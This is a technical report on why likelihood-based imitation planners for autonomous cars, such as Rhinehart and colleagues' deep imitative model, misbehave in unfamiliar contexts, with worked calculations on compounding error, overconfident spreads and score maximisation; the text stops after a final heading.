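# Out-of-distribution contexts and the failure of likelihood-based planning with learned densities

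## Planning with a density learned from demonstrations

In imitation learning, a system learns to act from recordings of an expert performing a task. Engineers use it for robots and self-driving cars because demonstrating good driving is much easier than writing rules for it. The simplest systems map current sensor readings to the next action. More complex ones learn a probability density that scores whole plans by how likely an expert would be to follow them, then search for the plan with the highest score. This can work well in situations that resemble the recordings, but in other situations the scores can stop reflecting what an expert would do, and the search may choose a dangerous plan.

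A car is approaching a T-junction, where it must turn left or right. Everything its planner observes before planning is the context, x. Rhinehart, McAllister and Levine (2018), in *Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control*, built a planner for a simulated car. Its context is a laser scan of the surroundings, the car's last few positions and the state of the traffic light. A plan, y, is a sequence of future positions s_1, s_2, …, s_T on the ground. In their system, T is 40 and the positions are a tenth of a second apart, so a plan covers four seconds and contains eighty coordinates. A simple controller then calculates the steering, throttle and braking needed to move the car from each position to the next.

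The demonstrations are N recorded pairs (x_i, y_i) of a context and the plan that the expert then followed in it. A neural network learns the expert density q(y|x) from these pairs. This density scores how likely an expert is to follow plan y in context x.

Learning a density over plans, instead of training a network to output a single plan, helps when experts act differently in the same situation, as even one expert may from day to day. Suppose that half the demonstrations at the T-junction turn left and half turn right. A network that outputs one plan and is trained to minimize squared error does best by predicting the average of the two, which runs straight ahead into whatever is at the end of the road. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, treats this averaging of distinct strategies as a source of error separate from a poor fit to the data. A density avoids this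 error because it can be high on both turns and low in between. It can also score plans that nobody drove, so an operator can choose the destination after training.

### The training and planning objectives

Training chooses the network's weights, written θ, to maximise the average log-score of the demonstrations:

(1/N) Σ_i log q(y_i | x_i; θ)

The sum runs over the N recorded pairs, and q(y_i | x_i; θ) is the density that the network with weights θ assigns to what the expert did. Scores use the natural logarithm and are measured in nats, so a plan that scores one nat more than another has about 2.7 times its density. Because q is a density rather than a probability, it can exceed one, and a log-score can be positive. A single score therefore means little by itself, but the planner can compare the scores of two plans in the same context to find which is more expert-like under the model.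 The average covers only the recorded contexts, so the training data do not directly check the score at any other x.

To make q something a computer can evaluate, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, split it into one factor per time step:

q(y|x; θ) = Π_t N(s_t; μ_t, Σ_t), for t from 1 to T

Each factor N is a two-dimensional Gaussian. Its centre μ_t is the predicted position of the car at step t, and its covariance Σ_t describes how widely expert positions scatter around that centre. The network computes both from the context x and the earlier positions s_1, …, s_{t−1} in the plan. If the scatter at some step has a standard deviation of half a metre in every direction, a position one metre from the centre scores two nats lower than the centre. A position two metres away scores eight nats lower, which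 means its density is about 3,000 times lower. The score of a whole plan is the sum of the scores of its steps.

Although a single Gaussian has only one peak, the product of the Gaussians avoids the problem of the averaged plan because each centre depends on the positions before it. If the first few positions in a plan drift left or right, the later centres move in the same direction. The product can therefore give high density to both turns, and Filos and colleagues found it sufficient for their purpose without a more flexible family of densities.

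So far the model describes how experts drive and contains nothing about where this particular car should go. The planner adds that through a goal likelihood, p(G|y), which is high for plans that end near the destination G. It then carries out the plan y that maximises

log q(y|x; θ) + log p(G|y)

The sum follows from Bayes' rule. The planner searches for the most probable plan given both the context and the goal. The logarithm of a plan's probability given both equals the sum above minus a term that is the same for every plan, so the plan with the highest sum is also the most probable. Choosing the plan this way is called likelihood maximisation.

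A common goal likelihood is a Gaussian centred on the destination with a tolerance ε. A plan that ends d metres from the destination then loses d²/(2ε²) nats. If ε is one metre and the destination is on the road to the left, a right turn that ends twenty metres away loses 200 nats, so the car turns left even where experts mostly turn right. If the navigation system has instead placed the destination three metres off the correct lane, staying in the lane loses only 4.5 nats, and the planner will swerve only if doing so lowers the log of the expert density q by less than that. Rhinehart and colleagues describe other forms, such as a polygon in which the plan must end, or an added penalty for potholes that an operator marks on a map after training. Without such additions, all the information in the objective about kerbs, pedestrians and traffic rules comes from q, because the goal term depends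 only on how far from the destination the plan ends.

The planner cannot try every sequence of positions, so it uses gradient ascent. It starts with an initial plan, computes how the objective would change if each position moved slightly, shifts the positions in the direction that improves the objective, and repeats. The weights θ and the context x stay fixed throughout. OATML's *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020), a blog post by the Oxford research group explaining the work of Filos and colleagues, includes sample code that starts from eight random positions and takes twenty such steps.

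### Two kinds of uncertainty, and two kinds of oddity

At the T-junction, the model may be unsure whether the expert will turn left or right. More recordings would not remove this uncertainty, because it comes from variation in the expert's behaviour, but knowing the destination would reduce it. The model represents this uncertainty with the covariances Σ_t and separate ridges for the two turns.

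Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model itself. It arises because many settings of θ may fit the demonstrations about equally well, and more data would reduce it. A single trained network gives no direct measure of this uncertainty. It may return narrow Gaussians, and hence a sharply peaked density, in a context for which it has no data. A common remedy is an ensemble, a set of K models trained separately on the same task, usually from different random starting weights. The models tend to agree where demonstrations are plentiful, because the same data constrain them all, but they can diverge where data are lacking. Filos and colleagues use the variance of the models' log-scores for a plan as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, and they also combine the scores when choosing a plan.

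An unusual plan is easily confused with an unusual context. Suppose the car is at a type of junction that appears thousands of times in the demonstrations, and the planner considers mounting the pavement. Because the context is familiar, the expert density has ample data here and should give this unusual plan a very low score, as it is meant to.

Roadworks could turn the junction into something no demonstration contains, with barriers across one lane and temporary markings that contradict the painted ones. The planner might then evaluate a gentle left turn at moderate speed. Thousands of recorded plans have a similar shape, but the model has little basis for judging whether an expert would follow this plan here. The plan may still score highly. Since q(y|x) is a density over plans given the context, it does not measure how rare the context is, and a high score does not show that the demonstrations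 included anything like x. Contexts that the process behind the demonstrations would rarely or never produce are called out-of-distribution or unfamiliar, and the rest of this report is about the failure of likelihood maximisation in them.

### New surroundings

The most obvious source of unfamiliar contexts is a change of place. OATML give the example of a system that learned to drive in Pittsburgh and Los Angeles and then has to drive in New York, where the streets and the habits of other drivers differ. People can make such a move without learning to drive again, but a learned model is not guaranteed to.

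No two junctions are identical, so familiarity is a matter of degree, and a useful network must handle some junctions it has not seen. Whether it does depends largely on which features of the recordings it has learned to rely on. Filos and colleagues point out that simple strategies, such as staying in the lane and keeping clear of other cars, carry over well from one place to another, but that a network trained directly on sensor data may also learn features that only happen to accompany good driving. If every stop line in the training city lies beside a certain kind of kerb, a model that responds to the kerb will pass every test in that city, but may drive through a stop line in another city where the kerb is different.

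### The planner's own errors

A car can also reach unfamiliar contexts without leaving the training city. The demonstrations show the roads as an expert sees them, from the centre of the lane and at a sensible speed. An imitator makes small errors, and each one changes what the sensors register next. If the car drifts half a metre towards the kerb, it gets a view that careful drivers seldom see, its next plan is likely to be a little worse, and the drift may grow. This process is usually called compounding error.

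Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad it can get. Suppose that the imitator makes a mistake with probability δ per step when it acts in situations that the expert would have visited, that the task lasts H steps, and that no step costs more than 1. Then

cost of the imitator ≤ cost of the expert + H²δ

One factor of H arises because a mistake can happen at any of the H steps, and the other because, in the worst case, every step after the mistake is also lost. If the imitator makes one mistake in a thousand steps and the task lasts a hundred steps (ten seconds of driving at ten decisions per second), the extra cost can reach 10. It would be 0.1 if mistakes had no effect on later situations. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the bound is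 tight, meaning that there are tasks on which an imitator does this badly.

They also propose a remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner acts, an expert supplies the correct action for each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains again on the enlarged set of demonstrations. The guarantee improves to uHδ, where δ is now the mistake rate in the learner's own situations and u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost. If an expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to H. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard method. However, DAgger needs an expert on call, which a planner that learns only from recordings does not have.

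The quadratic bound is a worst case, and later work has improved on it. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, summarise a result from *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024): the bound on the extra cost grows only linearly with H if the imitator is trained by maximising log-likelihood, as the expert density is, and if the set of candidate policies is finite and includes the expert's. However, the argument depends on learning the expert's behaviour in a very strict sense, close to reproducing each action exactly. This is feasible for discrete actions such as chess moves, but an imitator of a deterministic expert will almost never exactly match continuous actions such as steering angles and positions.

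The theoretical results are much worse for continuous actions. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that in some families of tasks, an imitator can fit the demonstrations closely and still incur an error, once it acts for itself, that grows with the number of steps H at least as fast as 1.05^H times the fitting error, up to a fixed ceiling. Over a hundred steps that factor is about 130. This happens even though the expert is smooth and deterministic and disturbances die away exponentially fast, both when the system runs by itself and when the expert controls it.

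The proof uses two possible worlds. In each, the expert's corrections keep the system stable, but the corrections that suit one world would destabilise the other, and the imitator cannot tell from the demonstrations which world it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds but would copy the expert badly. To copy the expert well, the imitator must commit to one set of corrections, and in one of the two worlds its small errors then compound. The result holds for every learning algorithm that returns a policy of the specified type.

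The theorem, however, covers only smooth policies that react to the present state alone and whose random noise, if any, is the same everywhere. A planner that maximises a density over several seconds of motion does not obviously fit that description, because its best plan can jump from a left turn to a right turn after a tiny change in x, and it may carry out part of a plan before it plans again. Simchowitz and colleagues show that their construction fails if any one of the restrictions is dropped, and that simple imitation also succeeds when the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. So the theorem does not prove that likelihood-based planners must drift, but it does show that a stable vehicle and a close fit to the data are not enough to prevent drift.

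Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, trained robot policies by imitation on Libero-90, a set of ninety simulated manipulation tasks with fifty human demonstrations each. Policies that chose each action from the current camera image succeeded in 68.9% of attempts, while those that used an image several steps old succeeded in 94.0%. The older images helped because less error had accumulated by the time they were taken, so the situations they showed were closer to the demonstrations.

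Another part of the explanation is that the human demonstrators had habits that the current image does not reveal. In one task they pause for several steps at the handle of a drawer before pulling it, and the image hardly changes during the pause. A policy that reacts only to the current image cannot reproduce a pause of fixed length, so it leaves the expert's path at the handle. This small imitation error, made in a familiar context, leads the policy into states that the demonstrations do not cover.

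### Deliberately altered inputs

Finally, someone may create an unfamiliar context on purpose. Much of the published evidence concerns trajectory prediction, the part of a self-driving system that forecasts the paths of nearby vehicles. The planner uses these forecasts as inputs, and some of the forecasting models closely resemble the expert density in that they learn a distribution over future paths from recorded traffic.

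Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, measured how much forecasts of another car's movement change when its recent path is altered slightly to mislead them. The altered path had to be one that a real car could drive, and no position could move by more than a metre. Across three prediction models and three datasets of recorded traffic, the average prediction error rose by around 150%. In 62.2% of cases the forecast shifted by more than half the width of a lane, enough to place the other car in the wrong lane by the end of the prediction. Acceleration changed far more often in the altered paths than in normal driving, so although each position was unremarkable, the training data rarely contain sequences like these.

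Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, describe even state-of-the-art predictors as still highly vulnerable to mild changes in their inputs. Their defence, randomised smoothing, consistently improved robustness without reducing accuracy on normal traffic. Accuracy on normal traffic is also a poor guide to a model's robustness. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026), imitation models trained on recordings from real intersections all had low prediction errors on unaltered inputs but differed in how sensitive they were to altered ones.

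Most of these figures are distances between a predicted path and the real one, and *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (2024) cautions that a large distance does not necessarily lead to a collision. A wrong forecast matters when the planner acts on it, as sometimes happened in the case studies by Zhang and colleagues. The consequences included hard braking for a car that was driving straight in its own lane.

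## Why the scores go wrong, and why maximising makes it worse

Training barely constrains the shape of the expert density in unfamiliar contexts. Searching for the highest score then favours plans whose scores happen to be too high. These are separate problems, so fixing one may not fix the other.

### What training leaves open

Let p(x) be the frequency with which the process behind the demonstrations produces context x, and let p(y|x) be the expert's true distribution over plans in that context. As the number of demonstrations grows, the average log-score that training maximises approaches

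∫ p(x) ∫ p(y|x) log q(y|x; θ) dy dx

This expression is highest when q equals the expert's distribution in every context that occurs. The shortfall from that highest value is

∫ p(x) KL(p(·|x) ‖ q(·|x; θ)) dx

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount, in nats, by which the expert's true log density exceeds log q on the plans the expert follows. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Maximum likelihood therefore minimises the average divergence between expert and model, with each context weighted by how often it occurs in the demonstrations.

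In a context that the process never produces, p(x) is zero, so the divergence has no weight in the training objective. An engineer could replace q there with a density that peaks on driving into a wall, and the objective would stay the same. The objective constrains the model only on the support of p(x), which is the set of contexts that can occur.

Errors in rare contexts have little effect on the average log-likelihood. If one context in a million shows a burst water main and the model is wrong by 50 nats there, the average worsens by 0.00005 nats. A finite dataset may also miss such contexts. Rhinehart and colleagues trained on 60,701 scenes. If these were independent draws, a kind of scene with a frequency of one in 100,000 would more likely than not be missing from the dataset.

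*Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) states that statistical predictions beyond the data can be arbitrarily wrong unless we explicitly assume something about how the target behaves there. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) gives a small example with 100 networks that differ only in their random seeds. The training inputs take just two values, 0 and 1. All the networks predict well at both values, but each behaves differently at inputs between 0 and 1. An unfamiliar context therefore need not be extreme, because it can lie between the training inputs.

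The argument considers only the training objective, but other factors also shape a network. The same weights produce the density in every context, so fitting familiar junctions also changes the output at unfamiliar ones, often for the better. For example, a network built to be invariant to shifts in position will treat a shifted input like the original even if training included no shifted inputs. The model's output outside the support therefore depends on its architecture and the details of training, and it can't be checked against the demonstrations.

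### Why the score does not measure familiarity

One might hope that a strange context would at least lower the scores of all plans. The definition of a conditional density rules this out. For every x,

∫ q(y|x) dy = 1

If the density falls for some plans, it must rise for others. This is true of the Gaussian models of Rhinehart et al. and Filos et al. because each factor integrates to one, whatever mean and spread the network outputs. Even a laser scan full of random noise therefore yields a complete distribution over plans, with a maximum that the planner can search for.

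The definition of conditional probability shows where the information about rarity goes:

log q(y|x) = log q(x, y) − log q(x)

If a context becomes a million times rarer while the expert's behaviour in it stays the same, both terms on the right fall by 13.8 nats and their difference does not change. To measure rarity, a system needs something besides the expert density, such as a density fitted to the contexts, which some self-monitoring robots use.

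The peak of the density can still move up or down. If the network predicts wider spreads, the same total probability covers more plans and the highest score falls. This would be desirable in an unfamiliar context, but the training objective does not require it there. Wide spreads are also the right prediction at a familiar roundabout where experts vary a good deal. Even when the network behaves well, a low peak can therefore indicate either an unfamiliar context or a familiar one where experts vary.

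### How networks extrapolate positions and spreads

Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function (plus a constant) in each. The outermost regions extend indefinitely, so the network continues to follow the same linear function however far the input moves within one of them. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the predictions of very wide ReLU networks trained by gradient descent become linear along any straight line out from the origin.

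Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks to compute x² from examples between −3 and 3. At the upper edge of the data the curve has a slope of about 6, so a ReLU network continues roughly along the line 6x − 9. At x = 6 that line gives 27 instead of 36, and the gap widens further out. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs have upper and lower limits, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) states informally that sigmoid networks converge to a constant as they approach the border of the training data. The correct value at the border is 9, and the network that Rocha and colleagues measured levelled off well beyond that point.

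Extrapolation can also succeed. Rocha and colleagues point out that a ReLU network can learn the absolute value |x| and extend it correctly to any distance, because |x| is made of two straight lines and the training data cover both. They conclude that a model generalises beyond its data only if its representation has the same structure as the process that produced the data. That standard is stricter than a planner needs, since a path a few centimetres from the ideal one is still drivable. But nobody can tell from a good fit to familiar roads how far beyond them the model's error stays tolerable.

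Predicted spreads have problems of their own. For a single coordinate, let r be the distance between the recorded position and the predicted centre, and let σ be the predicted standard deviation. The log-score is then

−ln σ − r²/(2σ²) − ½ ln(2π)

For a given r, this score is highest when σ equals r. A large network can often reproduce every training example almost exactly, making r nearly zero. Training can then keep raising the score by shrinking σ. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) call this variance overfitting in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*. In their experiments, it shrank the predicted variances to near zero and made the uncertainty estimates on new data extremely poor, unless they recalibrated the variances on data held out from training. Many existing methods did well with recalibration. However, held-out data from the same roads can correct the variances only for roads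 of that kind.

Jordahn and colleagues also explain why making a network smooth does not solve the problem for Gaussian models. A classifier's confidence must pass through 50% at the boundary between two classes, so if its output cannot change quickly, it must stay uncertain for some distance on either side. But a Gaussian model outputs its centre and spread separately, so both can change slowly while the spread stays tiny everywhere.

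*Reliable training and estimation of variance networks* (Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg, 2019) shows both faults in a toy problem. The data follow a wavy curve for inputs between 0 and 10, with noise that grows along the curve. A network trained by maximum likelihood finds the curve almost perfectly but considerably underestimates the noise. Outside the data, its predicted centre is wrong, yet its predicted variance does not rise. Because likelihood training does not produce that rise, the proposed repair builds it in. It measures the distance from a new input to a set of reference points that represent the training data, and moves the variance towards a preset value as the distance grows.

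Pedestrian forecasting uses the same kind of two-dimensional Gaussian at each step. Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026) argue in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* that likelihood training can produce spreads that are too small, which makes a planner unsafe, or too large, which makes it overcautious. If every predicted spread is half its proper size, a region that should contain the true position 95% of the time contains it only about 53% of the time.

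### Confident extrapolation and the drift to a typical answer

Two bodies of work give apparently opposite accounts of what networks do far from their data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings a ReLU classifier's confidence in some class as close to 100% as one likes. The proof requires inputs that can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that pixel values cannot, but a search can still find noise images that produce high confidence.

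By contrast, *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found in experiments with images and text that predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is close to the best answer one could give without seeing the input. For a classifier it is the overall frequency of each class, and for a Gaussian model it is an average centre with a wide spread. The pattern held across eight datasets, three training objectives and two families of architecture. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the output came mostly from the terms that each layer adds regardless of its input.

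Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including inputs deliberately altered to fool the network. Most of their tests used classification tasks. For Gaussian models, the evidence comes from two image datasets and some illustrations on digits and small photographs, where the predicted variance grew with the shift.

According to Rocha and colleagues, the two accounts apply under different conditions. Networks with few inputs, unlimited outputs and no normalisation layers (layers that rescale internal signals) tend to diverge, while networks with many inputs and layers that bound the signals tend towards a constant. The driving model of Rhinehart and colleagues has features of both. It takes in a laser grid of 80,000 numbers, but also a handful of recent positions. Its last hidden layer has bounded units, so its predicted corrections to the path must level off, though not necessarily at a sensible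 value. The spread comes from the exponential of a network output, so lowering that output by 0.69 halves the spread.

A planner could get into trouble if the network extrapolates confidently, because the density then has a sharp peak around a centre that may be wrong. For example, if we consider only the last position in a plan, the destination might lie three metres to the side of the predicted centre, with a goal tolerance of one metre. With a predicted spread of half a metre, the highest combined score is 0.6 metres from the centre. With a spread of a quarter of a metre, it is less than 0.2 metres away. A mistaken but confident density therefore keeps the car close to the predicted path, even when the destination would draw it towards a safer one.

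If predictions instead drift to a typical answer, the spread may grow to five metres. The best final position is then 2.9 metres from the centre, almost exactly at the destination. The planner will go more or less wherever the navigation system points, so the car loses the protection that the expert density is supposed to give.

The typical answer may not be a safe action either. In Rhinehart and colleagues' model, each predicted centre continues the car's current motion, with a correction added by the network. The average correction over all the demonstrations is probably small, because drivers brake about as much as they accelerate. If the network's correction drifts to that average, the predicted path would then continue at roughly the current speed and direction, which is harmless on an empty road but would cause a crash if there were a barrier ahead.

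Kang and colleagues show how much the training objective matters here. In their task, a system could classify an image for a reward of +1 if right and −4 if wrong, or abstain for a reward of 0. One network learned to predict the reward for each option. With ten classes, the average reward for naming any one class is −3.5, so this network abstained more often as its predictions drifted towards the average. An ordinary classifier drifted in a similar way but never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in its training data. An expert density resembles the ordinary classifier, because its demonstrations include stops at red lights and behind queues but none where the expert stopped because the scene made no sense. Kang and colleagues leave imitation learning for future study, so it is unclear how far their result applies to driving plans.

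### Cues that only accompany expert behaviour

Besides extending a learned function too far, a network can learn the wrong function on familiar data and still fit those data well. Researchers call this causal confusion when the network relies on a cue that merely accompanies the expert's behaviour, like the kerb beside the stop lines.

Rhinehart and colleagues came across something similar, although they do not use the term. They adapted an earlier forecasting model that did not take the state of the traffic lights as an input. In some situations where the car had already stopped, the model's density was no higher for moving forward than for staying still. These cases disappeared when they added the light state as an input.

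A model could acquire such a habit from recordings of cars waiting at red lights. A car that waits thirty seconds, recorded ten times a second, supplies 300 contexts in which it is stationary. In about 260 of them, it stays put for the next four seconds. A rule that a stationary car remains stationary is therefore right nearly 87% of the time, though it fails when the car should set off. Without the traffic light as an input, the model has little else to go on.

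Supplying the right input does not guarantee that the network will use it. If two cues always occur together in the demonstrations, a model that relies on one gets the same average log-score as a model that relies on the other. The contexts that would distinguish them have p(x) = 0, so the support argument applies again. Because the cue it relies on worked in thousands of training examples, the network may produce a sharp but wrong density when that cue appears without the other, which can be worse than a vague or erratic prediction. Several networks trained on the same recordings may also make the same mistake.

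### Choosing the highest of several unreliable scores

The planner only has to rank plans correctly, so errors in the scores matter only if they change the ranking. Suppose there are two candidates, a safe plan and a crash plan, and an accurate model would score the crash plan 8 nats lower. The learned model adds an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero to each score. The planner chooses the crash plan if that plan's error exceeds the safe plan's by more than 8 nats.

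The difference between two such errors has a standard deviation √2 times that of each. If each error has a standard deviation of 2 nats, the standard deviation of the difference is 2.83 nats, and the crash plan wins about 0.2% of the time. If each has a standard deviation of 10 nats, that of the difference is 14.1 nats, and the crash plan wins about 29% of the time. Two models could differ this much even if both have errors that average zero.

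A real search compares far more than two plans. Let there be one safe plan and many crash plans, each truly 8 nats worse, with all the errors independent. The chance that some crash plan comes out on top is then:

| Number of crash plans | Error of 2 nats | Error of 10 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 29% |
| 100 | 9% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 24% | 99% |

Every extra crash plan is another chance for a large error in its favour. Extra safe plans help. With an error of 10 nats, the chance that a crash plan scores highest falls from 94% with a single safe plan to about 9% with 100 safe plans against 100 crash plans. In an unfamiliar context, though, safe plans may well be the minority, since there are many ways to leave a road and comparatively few to stay on it.

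The chosen plan's score is also the one most likely to be too high, because the planner picks the plan with the highest score. If 100 plans are equally good and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 10 nats, the highest score will be about 25 nats too high on average.

Errors in a real network are correlated, and the effect depends on which plans share them. If the model overrates every plan in a context by the same amount, the ranking does not change. If the errors of the safe plan and a single crash plan have a correlation of 0.9, the crash plan scores higher about 4% of the time at an error of 10 nats, compared with 29% when the errors are independent. Neighbouring plans are also likely to have similar errors because the network changes smoothly. If all 100 crash plans share one error, the chance of a crash falls from 94% to 29%, the same as with a single crash plan.

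However, when plans share errors in this way, each failure is more thorough. Suppose the model does not recognise a barrier and so overrates every plan that passes through it by 20 nats. All these plans now outrank the safe one, and a wider search or a fresh random start will not help. Causal confusion can produce errors of this kind, whose average is no longer zero. Gradient ascent adds a further difficulty because it follows the slope of the learned score, including its errors, and so moves towards overrated plans instead of finding them by chance.

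*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) gives experimental evidence of the effect from a neighbouring field, showing that searching through a learned model can be worse than not searching. The paper adds a search over possible actions to a trained controller for a simulated robot arm, using learned models to predict the actions' results. The search improved performance under altered conditions when it stopped looking ahead wherever the models disagreed too much. Without that limit, it did worse than the original controller. The setting differs from imitation because the search maximises predicted reward and deliberately disturbs the predicted states to prepare for bad conditions. Those disturbances may have caused some of the damage.

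### The best plan and typical plans

Maximisation also selects an unusual kind of plan when the density is perfectly accurate. Rhinehart and colleagues generate each position in a plan from random noise:

s_t = μ_t + σ_t z_t

Here μ_t is the predicted centre, σ_t is a two-by-two matrix that sets the predicted spread, and z_t is a pair of independent standard normal numbers. With 40 steps, a plan corresponds to 80 such numbers, which together form its latent vector z. The calculation that follows starts from this equation, and Rhinehart and colleagues do not carry it out themselves. It assumes that there is no goal term, that the search finds the true maximum, and that the spreads depend on the context and the step but not on the earlier positions in the plan. The log-score is then

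log q(y|x) = −40 ln(2π) − ½‖z‖² − (ln|det σ_1| + … + ln|det σ_40|)

Only the middle term varies between plans, and it is highest at z = 0, where every position is exactly on its predicted centre. The score of the best plan therefore depends only on the predicted spreads, not on whether the centres lie on a road.

For a plan sampled from the model, ‖z‖² averages 80, so sampled plans score on average 40 nats below the highest-scoring plan. The standard deviation of their scores is only about 6 nats, and fewer than one in ten thousand comes within 20 nats of the highest score. If the model is accurate, the experts' plans score like the samples, so the planner carries out a plan that scores far above nearly all the experts' plans. In a familiar context this is usually an advantage, because the highest-scoring plan resembles an expert's path with the small wobbles removed.

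The same gap makes expert scores a poor standard for judging a chosen plan. Rhinehart and colleagues report that chosen plans had an average log-score of about 104 over about 8,000 rounds of planning. Under the assumptions above, this implies typical spreads of eleven centimetres or slightly less per step. A plan that follows its predicted centres except for one sideways jump of about a metre in a tenth of a second would lose roughly 40 nats and still score as well as an average expert plan, although no car could follow it.

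Suppose the network halves every spread. The determinant of each σ_t falls by a factor of four, which adds 2 ln 2 nats per step. Over 40 steps the best plan gains 80 ln 2, or about 55 nats, so a score of 104 would become 159 although the plan itself is no better. This change is large compared with the goal log-likelihood, which averaged only −4 in the same tests. Even a 10% reduction in the spreads adds 8.4 nats, slightly more than the gap between the safe plan and the crash plan in the earlier example.

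In the actual model the spreads can depend on the earlier positions in a plan, so they can differ between two routes through the same context. The search can then raise the score by steering towards positions where the network predicts little variation, whether or not experts go there. More generally, density measures how concentrated probability is, not how much of it a region holds. For example, two groups of plans could have the same Gaussian shape in 80 dimensions, with one holding 99% of the probability and the other 1%. If the spreads in the 1% group are just 6% narrower, that group has the higher peak density. Maximisation would then always choose a plan from it, although random sampling would do so only 1% of the time. Training does little to remove such a group, because placing 1% of the probability on plans that no expert follows raises the training loss by only 0.01 nats.

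An overconfident model can therefore give its best plan a higher score in a strange context than in a familiar one. This happens if the predicted spreads are narrower in the strange context, and nothing in the training objective prevents that. If the spreads widen instead, as in the experiments by Kang and colleagues, the best score falls, and doubling them all lowers it by the same 55 nats. A system that treats a low score as a warning of a crash relies on the spreads widening in strange contexts.

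## Deep imitative models on familiar and unfamiliar roads

The deep imitative model, a planner by Rhinehart and colleagues, is useful for checking the arguments above because researchers have tested the same design both on roads like those in its demonstrations and on roads quite unlike them. They ran these tests in CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving.

### From laser scan to steering

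The system first divides the ground around the car into a grid of 200 by 200 cells. In each cell it counts the laser returns at ground level and, separately, those above it, so a wall or a parked car appears as a patch of cells with returns above the ground. Convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every location, turn these counts into eight features per cell. A separate network summarises the car's current position and the three before it. The simulator supplies the exact positions and the state of the traffic light, so the system does not have to estimate them.

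The model then builds a plan one position at a time. At each of the 40 steps, it looks up the grid features at the plan's current position and combines them with the summary of past motion and the light state. From these it computes the centre and spread of the next position, then generates that position from random noise as described earlier. This method is called an autoregressive flow, autoregressive because each position depends on the earlier ones and a flow because the calculation can be reversed. Given any plan, the model can recover the 80 random numbers that would have produced it and use them to compute the plan's density.

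The planner searches for the best plan by gradient ascent on these 80 numbers, starting from a random set, rather than on the positions themselves. Changing an early number also shifts all the later positions, so the path tends to bend as a whole. Rhinehart and colleagues expected this to make the search numerically easier, but they did not formally compare the two methods.

The final destination is usually much further away than a car can travel in four seconds, so a route planner marks points along the road every two metres, and the system takes the first twenty. In one of the most successful versions, the goal likelihood is the average of twenty Gaussians, one centred on each point, so a plan scores well if it ends near any of them. The car must average 36 km/h to reach the furthest point in four seconds, but it barely has to move to reach the nearest. The goal term therefore determines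 the road, and the expert density largely determines the speed. In the tests, the planner tended to choose nearer points at red lights and behind obstructions.

The controller then steers the car along part of the chosen plan before the system takes a new scan and plans again.

### Two similar towns

Rhinehart and colleagues trained the planner on 25 hours of driving recorded from CARLA's rule-based autopilot in Town01, one of the simulator's ready-made maps. They tested it there and in Town02, which was not in the training data. Each trip went to the most distant point on the road network. With other traffic present, the planner arrived without a collision on 92% of trips in Town01 and 100% in Town02.

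The difference in success rate between the towns probably means little. All the success rates for the model's versions in this benchmark are multiples of 4%, as they would be with 25 trips per setting. In that case, the two results are only two trips apart. A trip could also count as a success without obeying the traffic lights, and the planner ran 6.3% of red lights in Town01 and 12% in Town02.

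Planning with a density seems to have helped a good deal. For comparison, the researchers trained a network on the same inputs and demonstrations to output a target position directly. It kept the car stable on straight roads but had trouble at corners. It completed only 17% of trips in Town01 and 36% in Town02. But its architecture closely followed an earlier imitation system, so the density may not explain all of the difference.

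Town02 is a new map, but it closely resembles Town01. Both are small, flat towns whose streets mostly meet at right angles. Their buildings and street layouts differ, but the laser grid contains no colours or textures, and the model uses the features at each position along the planned path. A lane or T-junction in Town02 therefore gives the model much the same input as many in Town01. The car, the laser and the method of marking the route also stayed the same. Earlier imitation systems that used camera images performed worse in Town02 by a larger margin, and the best of them fell from 92% to 66%.

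A gap between the towns appeared when Rhinehart and colleagues made the task harder. In one test, they put all the route points on the wrong side of the road. In another, half the points were decoys, displaced at random by several metres. In a third, they simulated potholes that the planner had to avoid using a map it received only after training. With ten trips per town in each test, the planner completed 26 of 30 in Town01 and 19 of 30 in Town02. Without these complications, it had completed all ten trips in each town. The samples are small, but they suggest that the density left less room for error in the new town.

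### What the scores could detect

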